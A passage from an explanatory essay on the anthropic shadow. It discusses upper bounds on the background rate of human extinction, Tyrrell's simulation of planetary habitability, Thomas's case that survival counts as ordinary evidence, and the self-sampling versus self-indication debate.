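Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, estimated the risk from all natural causes together, including unknown ones, from how long humans have survived. They assume a constant extinction rate μ, so the probability of surviving t years is e^(−μt). This is also the likelihood of μ, meaning the probability of the evidence if that rate is correct. At an annual risk of 1 in 14,000, our species would have had only about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting 200,000 years, so they treat a risk that high as almost impossible. A less strict standard excludes any rate at which our chance of surviving this long would have been below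 one in ten.

| Start of the record | Years survived | Annual risk that makes survival a 1-in-10 event | Annual risk that makes survival a 1-in-a-million event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Older fossil in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

These limits apply only to risks that have stayed constant or fallen over human history, so they do not cover nuclear war or other human-made dangers.

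A long history might be misleading if humans needed a long time to become able to study it. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore recalculated the likelihoods on the condition that humans became observers, which they define as being able to do things like date fossils, before going extinct. They tried four models of when this happens:

- a single chance step that is equally likely at any time;
- a single step that becomes more likely with time, for example as populations grow;
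- a sequence of several chance steps;
- a fixed waiting time with no element of chance.

In the first model, the limits changed by less than a factor of two, however slowly observers tended to arise. If extinction rates were very high, the few species that produced observers would mostly have done so unusually early. Suppose a species typically dies out within 1,000 years, while observers take a million years on average to appear. The species that did produce observers would typically do so after about 1,000 years, and those observers would find a history far shorter than ours. The second and third models behave similarly unless their settings make early observers almost impossible.

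The fixed waiting time is the exception. If observers always take 200,000 years to appear, every observer will find a history at least that long, so its length gives no information about the danger. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think this model is implausible. At one extinction per 10,000 years, the chance of lasting 200,000 years is e^(−20), or about one in 500 million (they give one in 200 million). They argue that anyone who considers such unlikely survival should also consider observers arising unusually early, which is surely no less likely. There is also evidence against a fixed time, because art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before they became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

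They also compared the limits with evidence that depends less on human survival. Estimated extinction rates for mammals go up to about 1.8 per species per million years, and human-like species typically lasted between 620,000 and 970,000 years. Both are consistent with the limits from our own species' history. One estimate puts large supereruptions at once every 17,000 years, which is more frequent than the 1-in-87,000 limit, but such eruptions need not cause extinction. People in South Africa thrived before and after the Toba eruption, and most great apes show no sign of a population collapse at the time. This also weakens the 2010 paper's claim that Toba may have nearly wiped out humanity.

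### How Tyrrell's study relates to the argument

Ćirković and colleagues called for a simulation of "a large number of worlds" that suffer random disasters, and expected the survivors to be a strongly biased sample. Tyrrell's simulation of 100,000 planets resembles that proposal, but his study does not appear to come from the same line of research. The 74 references in his paper and the 26 in its supplement don't include the 2010 paper or either of the studies that set limits on catastrophe rates. For observer selection he cites Brandon Carter's 1974 paper on the anthropic principle, a 2004 chapter by Andrew Watson on Gaia, and Waltham's book. In *The Role of Chance in Earth Staying Habitable* he recalls that the idea came up as he finished his own book on Gaia, and that a meeting of mostly Earth scientists later rejected his suggestion that chance was involved.

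Tyrrell still uses similar reasoning when he warns that Earth's rates of heating and cooling, like its past shocks, may not be typical of other planets. The 2010 paper makes the more contentious claim that Earth's record misleads us about the dangers on Earth itself. On a related question, Coy and colleagues consider it unsettled whether survivorship bias has led researchers to overestimate how well silicate weathering regulates Earth's temperature.

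Comparing the number of shocks in Tyrrell's successful runs with the rates he set could show how large the shadow is. Suppose a planet expects 2.5 large shocks, the average in his model, and each has a 90% chance of ending the run. Successful runs would then contain only 0.25 large shocks on average, a tenth of the number expected. Tyrrell reports success rates rather than this comparison, and the actual reduction would depend on how often his shocks are fatal.

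Tyrrell's standard model also assumes that intelligence takes exactly 3 billion years to evolve on every planet. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reject this kind of fixed waiting time for humans. If intelligence can sometimes evolve much faster, most observers on dangerous planets would find that their planet had a short history, so Earth's long history would suggest that it is relatively safe. Tyrrell cites a suggestion that 100 million years might be enough. In one sensitivity analysis he varied the required time between 0.5 and 10 billion years, but he did this to test whether chance still mattered, not to estimate how often shocks occur.

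Tyrrell wants to know whether a planet that stayed habitable was bound to do so, while Ćirković and colleagues want to know how often a hazard strikes when the only record comes from a survivor. A planet can be lucky to have stayed habitable for billions of years and still face little danger in any given year. To use Tyrrell's rerun figure as an illustration, if Earth had only a 39% chance of staying habitable for 3 billion years, a constant risk would be about one in 3 billion each year. A planet with a very secure climate could also be dangerous for its inhabitants, because an eruption might wipe out an intelligent species without pushing the temperature outside Tyrrell's habitable range.

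## Does surviving so long make us underestimate the danger?

The Oxford philosopher Thomas argues that surviving so long does not make us underestimate the danger, and rejects the 5.5-fold correction. Survival is evidence that deadly catastrophes are rare. Given survival, the geological record is evidence that they happen more often than their recorded frequency suggests. Thomas argues that these two effects cancel, so the recorded frequency needs no correction.

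### How the two effects cancel

In the 2010 toy model, each period brings an eruption with probability P, and life survives each eruption with probability Q = 0.1. If life has survived 22 periods and the record contains two eruptions, we can compare the hypothesis that P is 1/2 with the hypothesis that P is 1/11, the recorded frequency.

| Evidence | Probability if P = 1/2 | Probability if P = 1/11 | Result |
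|---|---|---|---|
| Life survives 22 periods | 1 in 515,000 | 15% | favours 1/11 by about 79,000 to 1 |
| Two eruptions, given survival | 28% | 1.9% | favours 1/2 by about 15 to 1 |
| Both together | 1 in 1.8 million | 0.28% | favours 1/11 by about 5,150 to 1 |

The second row shows the effect behind the anthropic shadow. If eruptions are common, the planets that survive are mostly those that had unusually few, so two in 22 periods is a typical record for a survivor. If eruptions are rare, most survivors have had none. Thomas accepts this but says that looking only at the second row neglects the much stronger evidence in the first.

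The combined odds are the same as for a coin that lands heads twice in 22 flips. Given two eruptions, the chance of surviving both is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, whatever P is. We therefore learn nothing more about P from having survived, and we can treat the record like any other series of trials.

The same reasoning applies to eruptions that nobody could survive. Every observer would find a record with no such eruptions, and the 2010 paper concludes that this record is worthless. Thomas compares the record to a coin that lands tails 1,000 times in a row. The chance of heads may not be zero, but it is probably very low.

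He thinks a misleading comparison with fishing makes the anthropic shadow seem plausible. Someone whose net has six-inch holes will catch only large fish, and learns little about how many small ones are in the pond. But this is because the size of the holes doesn't depend on which fish are there. If someone had designed the net to catch every fish in that pond, the large holes would be good evidence that the pond contained no small ones. Our existence is like the second net, because it is more probable if eruptions are rare.

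Thomas also imagines Jill, a Martian whose planet has no eruptions, studying Earth's history alongside Jack, an Earthling. Only Jill could have discovered that an eruption had ended life on Earth. But they know the same facts about Earth, including that both of them exist. They differ only in that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, and neither of those facts is more probable at one eruption rate than at another. So if Jill should trust the recorded frequency of eruptions, Jack should too.

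### What this changes in the two limits

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues took it as given that humans became observers at some point, which is why their limit on the extinction rate disappeared when they assumed a fixed waiting time. Thomas objects that becoming observers is itself evidence of safety, because species that die out first never become observers. We also know that humans have become observers by now, not just at some point.

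When he includes both facts, the likelihood of each extinction rate is the original e^(−μt) multiplied by a constant. The limit of 1 in 14,000 a year therefore holds in all four models, including the one with a fixed waiting time.

Tegmark and Bostrom likewise took the evolution of observers as given, and based their limit on Earth's late formation. Thomas uses the full 13.7 billion years that our region of space has survived. The likelihood of an average interval of τ billion years between sterilising events is then e^(−13.7/τ), which falls to 5% when τ is about 4.5. This raises the minimum average interval from their 2.5 billion years to about 4.5 billion at the same level of confidence, and does not require a model of when planets form.

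### Can we treat survival as certain?

All this depends on counting survival as evidence. A critic could reply that nobody could have observed anything else, so survival should not change our estimate of the risk.

In *Against Anthropic Shadow* (2022), Toby Crisford tests this reply with a game of Russian roulette. You choose at random between two guns, one of which fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. You pull the trigger and survive. If survival were no evidence about which gun you hold, you would have no reason to keep it for a second round. But players who plan to keep their gun survive both rounds about half the time, while players who plan to switch survive both about one time in 1,000.

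Jonas Moss defended the critic's position in the comments on Crisford's post, but later conceded that the position looked incoherent. It treats survival as certain when we estimate the risk, but not when we decide what to do next.

Will Howard raised a similar objection in an online discussion of Thomas's paper. In his example, players repeatedly draw a ball from a jar and lose if it is red. Anyone still playing has seen no red balls, however many the jar contains, so Howard argued that players should not take their survival as evidence that red balls are rare. He withdrew the objection after simulating the game and finding that players did best when they treated their draws as ordinary evidence. More players survive when the jar contains few red balls, which offsets the bias in what survivors see.

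*Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026) makes a related point about the origin of life. A selection effect explains why we do not observe a lifeless world, but not why a world with life exists.

### Many planets with the same unknown risk

In the roulette game, a single player with the dangerous gun will probably die, but if billions of planets face the same danger, some will survive whatever the risk is. Thomas describes a researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet. None has had a fatal heart attack, but this reveals little about the diet, because some people would have reached 100 anyway. If the researcher had picked ten young people at random and all had reached 100, the evidence would be much better. With many planets, it is less obvious which case resembles ours.

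Philosophers have proposed two rules for such problems. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were drawn at random from all the actual observers in your reference class, meaning the group you count yourself among. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is also evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist.

The two rules agree when every hypothesis that still fits the evidence implies the same total number of observers. In *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math*, Jessica Taylor imagines a single inhabited planet where the Cold War had either a 99% or a 10% chance of causing extinction. The total population is the same whenever people survive. Someone alive afterwards should favour the lower risk by 90 to 1 under either rule.

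Self-indication and self-sampling can give different results when there is a second planet, because the total number of observers then also depends on whether that planet survived. In the discussion of Thomas's paper, Lukas Finnveden supposes that two planets each face the same risk of being wiped out after the first of two periods, and that this risk is equally likely to be 1/2 or 1/10. For someone alive in the second period, the probability that the risk is 1/2 falls to 35.7% under self-indication and 38.5% under self-sampling.

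The difference can be much larger when there are many planets. Suppose the 2 billion suitable planets in Tyrrell's estimate all share the same unknown P, and observers appear only on planets that survive 22 periods. If P is 1/2, about 3,900 planets survive, and about 1,100 of those have had two eruptions. If P is 1/11, about 306 million survive, and 5.7 million of those have had two.

Under self-indication, we compare the number of planets like ours at each rate, which is 5.7 million at the lower rate and 1,100 at the higher. The evidence therefore favours the lower rate by 5,150 to 1, just as it did with one planet. Under self-sampling, we compare these planets' share of all inhabited planets, which is 1.9% at the lower rate and 28% at the higher. The evidence then favours the higher rate by 15 to 1, so the anthropic shadow again applies in full.

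Crisford also finds that self-sampling can bring the shadow back, but only if we restrict the reference class to observers at the same point in their planet's history as us. If equal numbers of people live in every period and we count all of them, including those on planets that later lose all life, the evidence again favours the lower rate, by about 560 to 1. Crisford considers the narrower class arbitrary. He compares the shadow to the doomsday argument, which holds that humanity will probably end soon because we would otherwise be unusually early among all humans. Bostrom, who co-wrote the 2010 paper, rejects that argument because it works only with a particular reference class.

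This is a good objection for dangers that arose after people existed, such as nuclear war, but it is weaker for dangers in the billions of years before there were any observers. If no planet can produce observers before its 22nd period, then counting all observers gives the same result as counting only those at our stage, so we don't have to choose between them arbitrarily. The anthropic shadow then depends on whether observers can evolve much earlier than we did, as it did in Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' work.

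Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) show in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* that using all of our evidence is not enough to settle such questions. In their example, a reasoner called Alice takes into account every detail of her memories and circumstances. If her evidence is only that someone with exactly those memories exists, it strongly favours a universe full of life, because more observers mean more chances for one of them to be Alice. She becomes 99.9% confident that life arises on more than one suitable planet in 1,000.

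Brewer and colleagues reject this conclusion and also take into account that Alice is the one selected from all the observers. Her existence then rules out only hypotheses under which there would probably be no observers anywhere. If there are a million suitable planets, for example, her evidence suggests only that the chance of observers on each is more than about one in a million. They also argue that the choice of reference class does not affect the conclusion as long as the class is large enough for the question. If observers could not evolve early, applying their method to the 2 billion planets would restore the anthropic shadow, since nearly any rate leaves some survivors.

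Thomas avoids choosing between the two assumptions. He argues that, in ordinary situations, our confidence in an outcome should match its known chance. We should not have to work out how a coin toss affects the total number of people before we can estimate the chance of heads. Self-sampling can require this, so his argument is a serious objection to it, though he acknowledges that the argument is controversial.

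Even under self-sampling, the shadow arises only if planets share the same unknown risk. If half the planets had the higher eruption rate and half the lower, nearly all observers with a record like ours would live on the safer ones, and both rules would favour the lower rate by 5,150 to 1. Finnveden adds that the shadow shrinks if many observers would exist regardless of the danger, like Jill on Mars.

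Vacuum decay fits the requirement best because it would follow from laws of physics that hold everywhere. The gap between the limits of 2.5 and 4.5 billion years reflects the same dispute. Tegmark and Bostrom ask the self-sampling question of how many observers would live on planets that formed as late as Earth, while Thomas also counts our region's survival as evidence. Supereruptions fit less well because their frequency depends on a planet's interior and probably varies between planets. For Earth's own hazards, the recorded frequency is therefore a better starting point than a corrected one.

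### Survival as evidence in Tyrrell's simulation

Tyrrell's planets have different feedbacks, so under both assumptions, survival is evidence that a particular planet is robust. A randomly chosen planet has an expected success rate of 1.45% before its first run and 39% after one success, about 27 times as high. But 61% of the planets that succeeded once would fail if they started again, so much of their success was luck.

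Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, gives a simpler example of how luck can remain important. Suppose there are 10,000 planets with a 1% chance of surviving and 10 that are certain to survive. Each safe planet is 100 times as likely to survive, but there are 1,000 times as many dangerous ones, so about 100 of the 110 survivors will have survived by luck. This is consistent with Thomas's argument, which covers how far survival should change our estimate but not what the estimate should be beforehand.

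The 39% figure is not a forecast of Earth's future, because a rerun differs from Earth's situation in two ways. A rerun begins at a random temperature, and some planets fail almost at once because they start in a zone where the temperature runs away. Earth has already avoided that, so its prospects are better than a rerun would suggest. A rerun also resets the long-term forcing to zero, whereas the Sun will go on brightening from its present level, which makes Earth's prospects worse.

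The dispute over the shadow matters more for features that all of Tyrrell's planets share, such as the typical size of their large shocks, which he set well above anything in Earth's record. If the size of shocks varies between planetary systems, Earth's mild record may be a poor guide to other planets but still a good guide to Earth. Trammell, who also took part in the discussion of Thomas's paper, draws the same distinction, treating Earth's long survival as growing evidence that Earth is hospitable but not that other planets are.

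### Could a lucky past leave Earth fragile?

Turchin accepts that the self-indication assumption rules out extreme versions of the shadow, but thinks a weaker version remains. He is not mainly worried about natural catastrophes. Suppose some process sterilises half of the surviving Earth-like planets every 100 million years. Only about one in 35 trillion would survive for 4.5 billion years, but those planets would still have an even chance of lasting another 100 million years.

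He worries that human activity could set off a long-overdue catastrophe. He compares the Earth to an overinflated balloon, which may last a while if left alone but will burst if pricked. In his main example, greenhouse gas emissions push the climate past an unknown threshold into runaway warming. If the climate is ten times as fragile as our luck makes it seem, he suggests, the threshold might be 4.5 °C of warming rather than 45 °C. But he gives no physical reason for assuming that a planet's fragility is inversely proportional to the length of its expected future.

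Whether a lucky planet is fragile depends on the kind of luck it had. If large asteroids happened to miss it, that luck did not make it more fragile, and Turchin agrees. But if pressure has been building under a volcano that happened not to erupt, a small disturbance may be enough to set it off.

In Tyrrell's model, a planet that has avoided large shocks can be safe at a stable temperature. But long-term forcing may also have brought it close to the point where that stable temperature disappears, and then a small push could make it uninhabitable. Our survival is compatible with both, so we would have to study Earth's climate to find out which is true here.

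About 55 million years ago, Earth warmed by around 8 °C and then recovered. Turchin argues that this should not reassure us much, because the episode might have had a 99% chance of ending in runaway warming and we could only have observed a recovery. On Thomas's reasoning, the recovery is still evidence of a lower risk, because it was 99 times as likely if the chance of disaster was 1% as it was if the chance was 99%. Turchin also gives a reason for caution that does not depend on the anthropic shadow. The present warming differs from past episodes in its speed and in the amount of methane it could release, so Earth's recovery from those episodes may not be a reliable guide to what happens next.
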